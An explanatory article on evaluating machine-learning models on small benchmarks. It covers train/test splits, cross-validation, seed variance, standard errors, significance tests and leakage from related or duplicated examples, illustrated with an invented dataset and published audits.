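# Comparing machine-learning models on small benchmarks: data splits, repeated runs and significance tests

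## What a comparison on a small benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a dataset with known answers and a rule for scoring a model's answers against them. Researchers use benchmarks to rank models and to argue that a new method improves on older ones. In work on text, they typically claim that a new method beats a baseline (the method or published score used for comparison) by a percentage point or two of accuracy, the share of examples a model labels correctly. Many of the datasets they use hold a few hundred or a few thousand texts, so chance alone can change a score by more than the claimed gain. Whether the gain is credible depends on how the researchers split the data, what they varied between repeated runs and which statistical test they applied.

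### Training sets, test sets and folds

Researchers divide a dataset into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, on which they measure its performance. Any such division is called a split. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the user guide of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, explains that the sets must be separate because a model that merely repeated the labels it had already seen would get a perfect score on its training data but be useless on new data. Researchers who also tune settings by hand need a third portion, the validation set, to avoid adjusting the model to the test set.

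Beyond that, the rules are loose. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarizes them as allowing anything on the training set and comparing models on the test set. It also reports that in image recognition, accuracies do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models largely does. This matters for small gains because a benchmark, on this view, mainly provides a ranking, and a ranking depends on the differences between scores.

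A single split leaves few examples for testing. With k-fold cross-validation every example serves for both purposes in turn. For k = 5 and 1,000 texts the procedure is:

1. Divide the texts into five parts, or folds, of 200.
2. Train a model from scratch on four folds (800 texts) and score it on the remaining one.
3. Repeat until each fold has been the test set once.
4. Average the five scores.

Five-fold cross-validation counts each text exactly once towards the result and requires five rounds of training. The number of folds also fixes the proportions of training and test data, so ten folds mean training on 90% and testing on 10%, as Potts notes in the Stanford lecture slides *Methods and metrics*. The alternative is to draw fresh random splits, in any number and proportion, but some texts will then appear in several test sets and others in none.

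Some small public datasets have no official split, so two papers that report accuracy on the same dataset may have used different test texts. Potts advises running every model on one's own splits, which is sound but not always feasible, because the older method's code may be missing or its training too expensive. The researcher then has only the published accuracy to compare against.

### The trained model and the method that produced it

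Training produces a model, a fixed function that takes a text and returns a label. The learning method is the procedure that turns a training set into a model, and it gives a different model for every training set. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the difference between a model and a method with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one model, builds it into the instrument and cares how accurate that model is. A company that sells an email program which learns to filter each user's junk mail never sees the final models, because they are trained on the customers' machines, so it has to choose the best method.

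Research papers nearly always make claims about how a method, such as a new way of training text classifiers, will perform when other people apply it to other data. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) therefore defines the quantity to estimate as the method's expected error over all training sets of a given size and over the method's own internal randomness. Automatic tuning counts as part of the method if it uses only training data.

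Cross-validation suits this purpose better than the blood-cell company's. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validated error estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the particular model at hand. If the noise is normally distributed, the cross-validated error and that model's error are statistically independent given the input features.

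The internal randomness comes mostly from the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) identifies two main ways the seed affects fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a specific task), through the order of the training examples and through the starting values of the model's parameters. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten runs of the language model RoBERTa on one dataset, with identical splits and different seeds, gave a mean accuracy of 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. That is an extreme case. On another of the paper's datasets the standard deviation was 2.2 points, which is still larger than many of the gains that papers report.

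A seed can set the starting point for training, but in scikit-learn it can also control how the software shuffles the data before splitting them. "Five seeds" may therefore mean five starting points on one split, five different splits, or both at once.

### Standard deviation, standard error and the error of an accuracy

The standard deviation describes how far individual values typically lie from their mean. For n values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$ it is

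$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

The standard error describes how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the whole exercise with new values. For independent values it equals $s/\sqrt{n}$. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of 36 people whose blood sugar has a mean of 106 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 30. The standard error is 30/√36 = 5, so the true population mean probably lies within about 10 of 106, although individual people vary far more than that.

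Habibzadeh adds that many authors prefer to report the standard error because it makes their data look less variable. A table entry such as "74.0 ± 0.7" is therefore ambiguous. If 0.7 is the standard error over five independent runs, the standard deviation between runs is about 1.6.

An accuracy has a standard error too, even when it comes from a single run. Score each test example 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true accuracy is p, each such score has variance p(1−p), and the mean of n independent scores has variance p(1−p)/n. Hence

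$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 81% on 200 test examples has a standard error of √(0.81 × 0.19 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from 75.6% to 86.4%. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many test examples.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test questions as a sample from a much larger population of questions that could equally well have been in the test. Readers want to know the accuracy on that population, and the 200 test questions give only an estimate of it, so the measured accuracy has a random error even though the test set never changes.

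The formula is best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty about a method. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, compares testing a model to tossing a biased coin. With 100 test examples and a true accuracy of 75%, the measured accuracy will often be as much as 7 points off. This is the best case, because the calculation ignores variation from training and assumes that the examples are independent. On real brain-imaging data, Varoquaux found errors of 10 points or more in either direction. Text examples are often not independent. The reading-comprehension benchmark DROP, for example, has many questions on each passage, and a model that misses one question will tend to miss others on the same passage. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

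The interval is also unreliable when n is very small. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives an error of zero, which is clearly wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a corrected version available in standard software. For 81% on 200 examples, it runs from 75.0% to 85.8%. The choice of interval hardly matters at this size, but it does with 20 examples.

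### Null hypotheses and p-values

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. For two learning methods, Dietterich's null hypothesis is that both have the same chance of misclassifying a random new example when trained on a random training set of a given size. The test then computes a test statistic, a single number that measures how far the results lie from what the null hypothesis predicts. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions hold.

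The model with 81% accuracy on 200 examples answered 162 correctly. Under the null hypothesis that its true accuracy is exactly 80%, the expected count is 160, and a count at least two away from 160 in either direction occurs about 79% of the time, so p ≈ 0.79. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less, so this one is not significant. At that threshold, a valid test will still declare a difference in about one of every twenty comparisons where none exists.

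People commonly misread p-values in two ways. One is to think that a p-value of 0.03 means the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true, when the calculation assumes that it is true. The other, which matters more for benchmarks, is to think that a tiny p-value must mean the new method is better. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, including assumptions about how the researchers collected the data and chose which results to present. A tiny p-value may therefore mean that the test examples were not independent, or that the researchers ran twenty variants and reported the best.

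### How small common benchmarks are

Eve and colleagues collected the sizes of heavily used datasets. The table lists several of their text and reasoning datasets and adds the standard error of an 80% accuracy when the test set is the whole dataset and when it is a fifth of it. Some of these tasks are not scored by accuracy, so the standard errors apply only to a task of the same size with right and wrong answers.

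| Dataset | Field | Examples | Error, all examples as test (points) | Error, one fifth as test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench | medical text | 207 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| CUAD | legal contracts | 510 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| SciDTB | scientific text | 798 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| MBPP | code generation | 974 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| PubMedQA | medical text | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SciFact | fact-checking | 1,409 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
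| MTS-Dialog | medical text | 1,701 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Some small benchmarks are widely used. Eve and colleagues count more than 5,700 citations for MBPP and more than 2,500 for PubMedQA. On OpenML, a public repository of datasets, more than half of the most-used 20% of datasets have fewer than 1,000 examples. Tests for the newest systems can be even smaller. Bowyer and colleagues list AIME, which has 15 competition mathematics problems, and FrontierMath, which has around 300 problems. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) compares software agents on 48 tasks from SWE-bench and 33 from AssistantBench.

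Benchmarks are usually said to be small because people have to label the examples. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), where annotators decided whether "they" referred to one person or several, crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay every worker but kept only some workers' answers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Annotators needed one to two hours per 100 examples. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of a similar order of magnitude, about £0.41 per example labelled by three crowdworkers.

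At these rates a thousand sentences cost less than 1,000 dollars, which suggests that money is not the main obstacle for tasks that laypeople can do. Expert labels can cost far more. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate of around 2 million dollars for CUAD, whose 510 contracts law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, or nearly 4,000 dollars a contract. Language models can now label text for a fraction of a cent per example, but a test set labelled this way measures agreement with the labelling model, including its mistakes. And a researcher who wants to compare a new method with a published score cannot simply add examples, because the published score was measured on the old dataset.

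### The running example

The dataset and scores in this example are invented. The dataset has 1,000 labelled sentences, taken from 250 passages of four neighbouring sentences each. The researchers use an 80/20 split, so each run trains on 800 sentences and tests on 200. An earlier paper published a baseline of 80.0%. The new method averages 81.2% over five runs, and the researchers report an improvement of 1.2 points.

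On 200 test sentences, a gain of 1.2 points is a difference of between two and three sentences. The standard error of one run's accuracy is about 2.8 points, more than twice the gain. Averaging five runs might reduce that error or barely change it, and a reader can't tell which from the two averages alone.

The comparison depends on how the researchers split the data. If they shuffled the sentences, most test sentences had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. This can cause leakage, where the training data contains information that helps on the test data but would not be available in real use. If they kept passages whole, the task was probably harder, and the baseline's 80.0% may come from the easier shuffled split.

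Repeated runs can vary the random seed or the data split. If a benchmark has 1,000 sentences and each split holds out 200 for testing, five runs with different seeds on the same split are all tested on the same 200 sentences. Averaging their scores reduces the variation due to the seed, but not the variation due to the choice of test sentences. Five new splits bring in other test sentences, but the scores are still related because all the splits draw on the same 1,000 sentences.

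The researchers may have compared five scores with the published 80.0% as if it were exact, or they may have run both methods themselves and compared the answers sentence by sentence. The published score is a measurement too, with a standard error of 2.8 points if it comes from 200 sentences.

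## Finding out how the data are ordered and which examples are related

The invented dataset is a file of 1,000 lines, possibly with no column to show that every four lines come from one passage. Splitting software will run on it anyway. In scikit-learn, k-fold cross-validation cuts the file into contiguous blocks unless the user asks for shuffling, while the function for a single training/test split shuffles by default. Two researchers who both accept the defaults can therefore run different experiments on the same data. The scikit-learn user guide mentions the difference in defaults, but it is easy to miss.

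Before splitting the data, the first task is to learn what the order of the file means and which examples are related. Knowing the order is not enough, because the publisher may have shuffled the file, which makes the order meaningless but leaves the related examples in the data.

### Usual orders

Many text files list their examples document by document, because annotators tend to work through one document at a time. Collections of posts may be ordered by author, and news articles are often ordered by date. The user guide gives news articles as an example of why careless shuffling is a problem. After a shuffle, many test articles have a training article from about the same time, which inflates the score.

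Other files list all the examples of one label first, which makes shuffling essential. If the invented dataset had 500 sentences of one label followed by 500 of the other, two-fold cross-validation without shuffling would train each model on one label and test it on the other, so the accuracy would be 0%.

Files also grow when someone appends one collection to another. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular fake-news dataset with 21,417 genuine articles from a single newswire and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The two groups are in separate tables, so if someone appends one to the other, an article's position in the file determines both its label and whether it came from the newswire.

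Shuffling such a file changes the order of the examples but not how people collected them. Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller (2023) point out in *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors* that if the data drifted during collection, the latest examples are a better guide to future performance than a random sample. Shuffling discards the order needed to identify those examples.

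### Usual relations between examples

Examples are most often related because they come from the same source. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of authorship in Romanian texts, cuts each work into short windows of characters and keeps all the windows from one work on the same side of the split, because a random split would put pieces of the same work in both training and test data. Posts by one person are related in a similar way, so *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) keeps each author's posts together to prevent its model from benefiting from recognising a writing style.

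Examples can also be copies or near copies of each other. People repost messages, and organisations buy the same things repeatedly, so the same line turns up many times in their purchase records. Generated text repeats too. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) uses product names from a generator with a limited number of combinations, and the same name can land in both training and test data. In data augmentation, researchers create near copies on purpose to enlarge a small class, for instance by swapping synonyms into its examples or deleting words from them.

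When items have several parts, each part needs its own check for overlap between the training and test sets, because parts can recur even when whole items rarely do. In one dataset, annotators rated how similar two sentences are under a stated condition. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) reports that only 0.38% of the test sentence pairs recur in its training set, but 27.08% of the individual test sentences and 40.75% of the conditions do.

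Related examples also raise the standard error of a score, as they did on DROP. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) calls ignoring this pseudoreplication. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) reports an extreme case, a medical evaluation set of 17,942 rows that a template generator had built from nine distinct sentences. In the invented dataset, the 200 test sentences may make up only 50 whole passages. If a model got all four sentences of each passage right or all four wrong, the standard error of an 81% accuracy would be 5.5 points instead of 2.8.

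### Five checks

A good place to start is the dataset's paper and metadata, which may show both how the data are ordered and which examples are related. In Bayizere's project, a field dating from the first version of the pipeline showed that every row in one evaluation split was built on a phrase that also occurred in training, but nobody had read that field.

A plot of one label's share in each successive block of 100 lines can show how a 1,000-line file is ordered. If half of all labels are positive and the order is arbitrary, a block's share has a standard error of about 5 points, so nearly all blocks should fall between 40% and 60%. Blocks at 0% or 100% mean the file is sorted by label. A steady slope suggests that it is sorted by date, and a sudden step suggests that one batch ends and another begins.

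Blocks that vary too widely but show no other pattern suggest short runs of equal labels. If all four sentences of each invented passage had the same label, a block would hold only 25 independent labels, and the standard error would be 10 points. Counting how often adjacent lines share a label is a more sensitive test. They would match about 87% of the time in that case and 50% in an arbitrary order. A flat plot does not rule out passages with mixed labels.

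**2. Comparing neighbours with random pairs.** You can turn each text into a vector, either from its word counts or with an embedding model (a model that gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors). If adjacent lines are clearly more similar on average than random pairs, the order is not random, and the distance at which the similarity fades gives the size of the groups of related texts.

Cummings and colleagues turn this into a significance test. For each example they find the ten most similar examples anywhere in the file and note how many lines away each one is. They compare these distances with the distances between random pairs. In a file of N examples, the share of random pairs at most d lines apart is

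$$B(d) = \sum_{d'=1}^{d}\frac{2(N-d')}{N(N-1)},$$

and the test statistic is the largest gap, over all d, between B(d) and the share the similar pairs actually show. To get a p-value they shuffle the file 25 times, recompute the statistic each time and smooth the results into a null distribution. With N = 1,000, only 0.6% of random pairs lie within three lines of each other. If every sentence in the invented dataset had its three passage-mates among its ten most similar sentences, the figure for similar pairs would be at least 30%.

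Experiments with the test used simulated points and photographs from ten classes, including a file with 250 airplane pictures in the middle of 2,500 random images. The test gave low p-values in almost every run when the order mattered. Plotting a separate score for each example along the file also showed where the airplanes were. A high p-value is weaker evidence, because a shuffled file full of duplicates would also produce one.

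**3. Counting test examples with a copy in training.** One way to find copies is to draw a trial random split, convert all text to lower case, remove punctuation and extra spaces, and count exact matches between the test and training sets. Matching on identifiers instead can miss copies. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a paper on translating problems into formal language, nearly a third of the benchmark rows repeated a training problem word for word, even though the benchmark and the training data shared no identifiers.

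The next step is to look for near copies, often with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words or phrases two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Any such measure needs a cutoff, and a loose one will count texts on the same subject as copies. The same can happen with images. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026), a standard image-matching method at a common setting flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection that had no duplicates. The paper's replacement method flagged 460 brain scans at a similarity cutoff of 0.98 and 432 at 0.995. A count that changes little with the cutoff is a good sign that the matches are real. Counting copies separately for each label also helps. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of scanned documents, the share of test items with a copy in training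 ranged from 2% for file folders to 82% for specifications.

Identical examples with different labels limit the accuracy a model can reach. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) studied public purchase records in which buyers had assigned a product code to each line of text. In the California records, texts that appear under more than one code make up 47.6% of the rows. A text-only classifier does best by giving each text its most frequent code, which yields 79.4% accuracy at the finest level of the code system, so a paper reporting 85% on these data would need explaining.

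**4. A classifier that sees only position or source can reveal a leak.** One version sees only the line number and copies the label of the nearest training line, using random folds. If the order doesn't reveal the labels, it should do no better than always guessing the most common label. If every invented passage had a single label, this classifier would get about 87% right without seeing the text, which beats the published baseline of 80.0%. In brain-recording research, a leak was found in much the same way, using a model with no language content.

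The same check works for the source, author or any other metadata column. In the fake-news data, Verma trained a classifier on only the subject field and got a perfect score, because genuine and fake articles have no subject value in common. Deleting the column doesn't remove the source, since the news agency's name occurs in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Vangala and colleagues classified images as tumour or no tumour from file properties such as image size and compression settings, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.959. A high score here shows that the source predicts the label. It doesn't prove that a given text model uses the source, but it means that high accuracy is no longer good evidence of the skill the benchmark is supposed to test.

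**5. Comparing one simple model's scores on a shuffled and a contiguous split.** Logistic regression on word counts is enough. If the contiguous score is much lower, neighbouring lines are probably related, unless the first check showed that the lines are sorted by label, which can cause the same drop. Repeating the shuffled split a few times shows how much its score varies by chance. With 1,000 sentences, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of at least 1.3 points, so a gap of one point means little.

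A gap of zero also doesn't rule out related examples in the training and test data. Verma found that training on older articles and testing on newer ones barely lowered the model's scores, since the publishers' house styles hardly changed over the period. Only a split by topic lowered the scores noticeably. Vangala and colleagues removed every near copy from the brain-scan test set, which made up 28.8% of the images, and balanced accuracy changed by less than a point on average. The remaining test images still shared patients and sources with the training data.

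### What recent audits found

Several audits from 2026 counted related examples under the split that researchers normally use, mostly a random one.

| Audit | Material | Relation to a training example | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta, Washington | purchase records | same text | 61.2% |
| Gupta, California | purchase records | same text | 60.7% |
| *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* | scanned documents | copy or near copy | 35.2% |
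| *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* | generated product names | same text | 34.1% |
| *Beyond Solver Verdicts* | formalization problems | same problem text | 31.4% |
| Verma | news articles | same text | 19.4% |

Gupta's figures come from 1.26 million purchase lines and hardly depend on the definition of a match. Across ten definitions, from identical bytes to the same set of words in any order, the share stayed between 54.7% and 61.9% in California and between 60.6% and 61.6% in Washington. Gupta also scored repeated and new texts separately, which is worth copying. On the California data, a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on word frequencies, correctly classified 56.0% of the repeated texts and 31.9% of the new ones. Some of that gap may arise because items that people buy often are easier to classify.

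Searching only for exact copies would have missed many of the related examples in a collection of Reddit posts on mental health. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, used 262,276 records, of which 113,081 were augmented versions of other posts. The schizophrenia class had grown from 500 posts to 35,000 records. They split the records at random and flagged two texts as near copies if their sets of overlapping five-word sequences had a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more. This flagged 29.1% of the 26,228 test records.

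They then traced each augmented record back to its parent post and found that 13,164 test records (50.2%) had a parent, sibling or offspring in the training set. The word-overlap check had missed 5,588 of these, about 42%, because it compares five-word sequences, and changing one word can change five of them. A 50-word post has 46 such sequences. Replacing one word in the middle leaves the two versions sharing 41 of 51 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.80. Replacing a second word elsewhere lowers the similarity to 0.64, well under the cutoff, though any reader would recognize the same post.

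The dependence also varied widely by class. It affected every schizophrenia record in the test set, 99.5% of the anxiety records and none of the suicidal-ideation records, because that class had not been augmented. The repaired split divided the original posts first, assigned each augmented record to its parent's side, and kept augmented records only in training. Because of reposts, 83 of 22,380 test posts still had a near copy in training, as measured by word overlap. An embedding model flagged 174, most of which the word-overlap check had not.

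The UCR archive has for years been the standard benchmark for classifying single time series, such as heart traces or power consumption. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced all 128 of its datasets back to their original studies and raised a concern about leakage for 41. In 17 of these, at least one test series is identical to a training series. In the other 24, the training and test sets share a source, such as a person or a recording session, in a way that undermines the task.

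The share of test series that are copies varies widely across the 41 datasets. PowerCons has 67 copies among 180 test series, while FreezerRegularTrain has one among 2,850. In Crop, where 16.4% of the test series are copies, a standard classifier got 99.2% of the copies right and 72.2% of the rest. In ElectricDevices, it got only 36.5% of the copies right and 75.2% of the rest, because some of the copies have conflicting labels. The check only finds series whose values match exactly, so the count of 17 is a minimum.

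Another 65 datasets lacked the information about people or sessions needed to tell whether the relevant sources were separate. These were marked "Unclear", which never counted as a pass. Only seven of the 128 were judged to have separate sources.

### When the source information is lost

Text datasets often lack source columns too. Boulila and colleagues could not check whether one person's posts were on both sides of their repaired split, because the posts had lost their identifiers, authors and dates when they were merged from five public collections. Sometimes this information can be recovered, and there are a few places to look.

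If a dataset lacks identifiers that show which examples are related, the original release may still include them. Vangala and colleagues audited a brain-scan collection that has no patient identifiers, although one of its source datasets does. They matched the images back to that source and found that 3,064 images came from only 233 patients. Of the test images they could trace, 95.5% came from a patient who also had images in the training set.

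If nobody has shuffled the file, its order may be enough to show which examples are related. The teaching notebook *cross validation grouping* uses the order of 1,797 images of handwritten digits, a dataset whose documentation mentions 13 writers but which has no writer column. The labels follow a pattern that starts with the digits 0 to 9 in order and occurs 14 times, each time for about 130 images. The notebook treats each of these stretches as one writer and suggests that there is one more stretch than writers because one person wrote two series. If so, it would be safer to merge those two stretches once someone identified them, because keeping them separate could put related examples on both sides of the split, whereas a group that is too large only makes the split coarser.

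When identifiers are missing, groups can be inferred from similarity. Boulila and colleagues had no record of which post each augmented text came from, so they matched each text to the most similar original post in its class. The median similarity of these matches was above 0.98, but they may have picked the wrong post where several originals were nearly identical. Similarity is worth checking even when identifiers are available. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) first removes training patents from the same family as a test patent, then any whose text is nearly the same as a test patent's. *bioLeak* (2026) gives a reason for the second step. In biomedical data, near-identical samples appeared in different studies, so holding out a whole study did not guarantee independence.

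Similarity checks can miss related examples. Bayizere wrote each medical complaint once in the first person and once in the third. For one complaint about fever and a rash, the two versions have a word overlap of only 0.40, well below the 0.85 cutoff in the project's near-duplicate check. Only the authoring record shows that the two belong together, so for data like these it is worth asking the people who made them which examples are related. If they can't help, it is best to state in the paper that the groups are unknown and to treat a score from random folds as probably too high.

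The invented dataset is an easy case. Suppose the researchers find that sentences become less alike when they are more than three lines apart, and that lines 4 and 5, or 8 and 9, are no more alike than random pairs. They can then number the passages from 1 to 250 by dividing each line number by four and rounding up. They should read a dozen passages to check the grouping, and save the passage numbers as a new column before anyone shuffles the file.

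## Choosing between contiguous blocks, random folds and grouped splits

How researchers split a dataset determines what is new to the model at test time, and therefore what the score measures. The researchers with the invented dataset have now numbered its 250 passages, so they can hold out whole passages and measure accuracy on sentences from new passages. Holding out random sentences instead would measure accuracy on new sentences from passages the model has partly seen. If the file had dates, they could also train on the older texts and test on the newer ones to measure accuracy on text from a later period. A method can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so neither random folds nor contiguous blocks are right in general.

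Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise researchers to decide what will be new when someone uses the model, such as a record, a patient or a hospital, and then hold out that unit. Holding out random sentences is right if, for example, a library has labelled 800 of its 1,000 sentences by hand and wants a model to label the other 200. In real use the model will have labelled sentences from the same passages, so learning from them is not leakage. Most papers claim more broadly that their method works on new texts of the same kind, and to test that claim they have to hold out whole passages.

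Gupta split the purchase records in four ways. The first split is random, and the second keeps all lines with the same text together. The third trains on earlier periods and tests on later ones, because a classifier in use is applied to later records. The fourth holds out whole suppliers, to simulate a new customer with unfamiliar suppliers. The splits by date and by supplier still have some repeated texts on both sides, which Gupta kept because they would also appear in real use. The estimates for new text held up in a commercial product, where human reviewers accepted 32.4% of the system's suggestions for new texts. This is close to the benchmark's estimates of 31.9% and 34.8% and far below the 56.0% for repeated texts in the California data. Reviewer acceptance is not quite the same measure as accuracy, but the gap between new and repeated texts is too wide for that to matter much.

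### How random folds distort a comparison

Take one test sentence from a random 80/20 split of the invented dataset. Its three passage-mates are among the other 999 sentences, 199 of which are also in the test set. The chance that all three are in the test set is

$$\frac{199}{999}\cdot\frac{198}{998}\cdot\frac{197}{997} \approx 0.008.$$

In the other 99.2% of cases, the training set contains at least one other sentence from the same passage, and on average it contains 2.4 of the three. Only one or two of the 200 test sentences come from a passage with no sentences in the training set.

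For groups of m related examples and a test share t, the share of test examples with a relative in training is roughly $1 - t^{m-1}$. More folds mean a smaller t, so more overlap. With two random folds, 88% of the invented test sentences would have a sentence from the same passage in training, and with ten folds 99.9% would. With leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one example at a time and trains on the rest, the share is 100%.

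Call this share s. The score on a random split is then a weighted average of two accuracies:

$$\text{score} = (1-s)\times A_{\text{new}} + s\times A_{\text{seen}},$$

where $A_{\text{new}}$ is the accuracy on new passages and $A_{\text{seen}}$ the accuracy on passages with a sentence in training. Suppose the baseline's accuracies are 79.0% and 80.0%, and the new method's are 78.5% and 81.2%. The new method is half a point worse on new passages, but the random split shows it 1.2 points ahead. The table gives the scores for other values of s.

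| Share of test sentences with a relative in training | Baseline | New method | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (grouped split) | 79.0 | 78.5 | −0.5 |
| 29% | 79.3 | 79.3 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 79.6 | 80.1 | +0.5 |
| 99% (random split) | 80.0 | 81.2 | +1.2 |

When two methods use the same leaky split, the measured gain between them is right only if both benefit equally from having seen the passage. It is therefore not enough to defend a leaky split, as researchers sometimes do, on the grounds that both methods used it. Here the baseline benefits by 1.0 point and the new method by 2.7, and the random split adds almost all of that 1.7-point difference to the true gain of −0.5. If the baseline memorises more than the new method, the split can instead hide a real improvement.

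Overlap between training and test data should help some methods more than others when they differ in how closely they can fit individual examples. On Gupta's Washington records, a method that copies the label of the most similar training text beat naive Bayes by 11.0 points on repeated texts but by only 4.5 on new ones. In *Refnd* (2026), which uses protein data, a neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.664 with the true values under a random split, compared with 0.599 for a linear model. When the split kept similar sequences from appearing in both the training and test data, the linear model was slightly ahead.

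As Baygin and colleagues point out, repeating the random split makes the estimate steadier, but it still doesn't measure performance on new texts. Scoring the repeated and new texts separately, as Gupta did, works when a random split leaves plenty of new texts in the test set. In the invented dataset, a random split would leave only one or two, so the researchers have to change the split to measure performance on new texts.

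### How contiguous blocks go wrong

By default, scikit-learn's *KFold* does not shuffle. Five-fold cross-validation on the invented file then happens to keep every passage whole, because the blocks end at lines 200, 400, 600 and 800, which are all multiples of four. The result is a grouped split, which avoids the leakage of random folds, but the order of the file causes other problems.

Contiguous blocks do worst when the file is sorted by label, which gave an accuracy of 0% in the earlier example with two labels. Five equal classes in order and five folds would also give 0%, because each test block would be a class that the model never saw in training. With ten folds, each test block is half of one class. The model trains on 100 examples of that class and 200 of each of the others, which biases it against the label it is tested on. This failure is less obvious, because someone who sees a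 score of 55% may think the task is hard.

Sorting also causes problems when one class is rare. In an example from the scikit-learn user guide, KFold splits 45 samples of one class followed by five of another into three blocks. The first two test blocks contain no samples of the rare class. The third contains all five, so the model tested on it had no rare samples in its training data.

One block may also be unusually hard. Suppose the last 200 lines of the invented file come from legal texts and the rest from news, and the baseline scores 84%, 83%, 82%, 85% and 66% on the five blocks. The mean is 80.0%, with a standard error of 3.5 points calculated from the spread of the five scores. A researcher who tests only on the last fifth of the file would report 66%. If both methods run on the same blocks, the hard block lowers both scores, so the comparison is still partly valid. It is not valid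 if the baseline is a published number from some other split. The low score suggests how the method would do on a kind of text missing from its training data, so it is better to report the block scores than to hide the difference by shuffling the lines.

In *cross validation grouping*, unshuffled folds of handwritten digits gave a lower average score than shuffled ones, and one unshuffled fold was noticeably worse than the rest. Folds that kept each writer's digits together also gave a less optimistic score than shuffled folds, which fits the idea that the model was learning the writers' habits.

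Block edges can cut through a group of related examples. With eight folds of 125 lines, six of the seven edges in the invented file would fall inside a passage. If passages varied in length, cuts would be almost certain with any number of folds. Each edge cuts at most one passage, so the effect is small. With five folds, the four edges could affect at most 16 of the 1,000 sentences, which would shift the apparent gain in the table above by less than 0.03 points. Cuts matter more when the related groups are long, such as whole documents.

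Finally, contiguous blocks give few test sets to average. A file can be cut into five equal consecutive blocks in only one way, so running KFold again gives the same five test sets. Starting the first block at a later line gives different blocks, but they overlap heavily with the original ones.

### Scikit-learn's stratified default

Many users get five-fold cross-validation in scikit-learn by passing the number 5 rather than calling KFold directly. If the model is a classifier, the library then uses stratified folds, which keep the share of each label about the same in every fold. Otherwise it uses plain KFold. A researcher who wraps a neural network in code that scikit-learn does not recognise as a classifier can therefore get contiguous blocks without noticing.

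Stratified folds solve the problem of a file sorted by label, but they are not random unless the data is shuffled. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *StratifiedKFold* preserves the order of the file within each class when shuffling is off. With five folds, the first fold gets the first fifth of the positive examples and the first fifth of the negative ones, and these two stretches can end at different lines of the file.

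Suppose the invented dataset has 500 positive and 500 negative sentences, and 110 of the first 200 are positive. The first test fold needs 100 of each, and it reaches its hundredth positive sentence near line 182 and its hundredth negative one near line 220. In the roughly ten passages between those lines, the negative sentences are in the test set and the positive ones are in the training set. A model that recognises one of these passages will have learned the opposite label for it, so this form of overlap can lower the score. It affects few sentences, but the default folds split some passages even when plain blocks would keep them all whole.

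### Grouped folds with groups assigned at random

To test whether a method works on new passages, the best general choice is to shuffle the passages and assign each whole passage to a fold. No test sentence then comes from the same passage as a training sentence. Shuffling also spreads hard passages over all the folds instead of filling one with them. There are far more ways to assign 250 passages to folds than to cut one file into contiguous blocks, so researchers can repeat the procedure with new folds each time.

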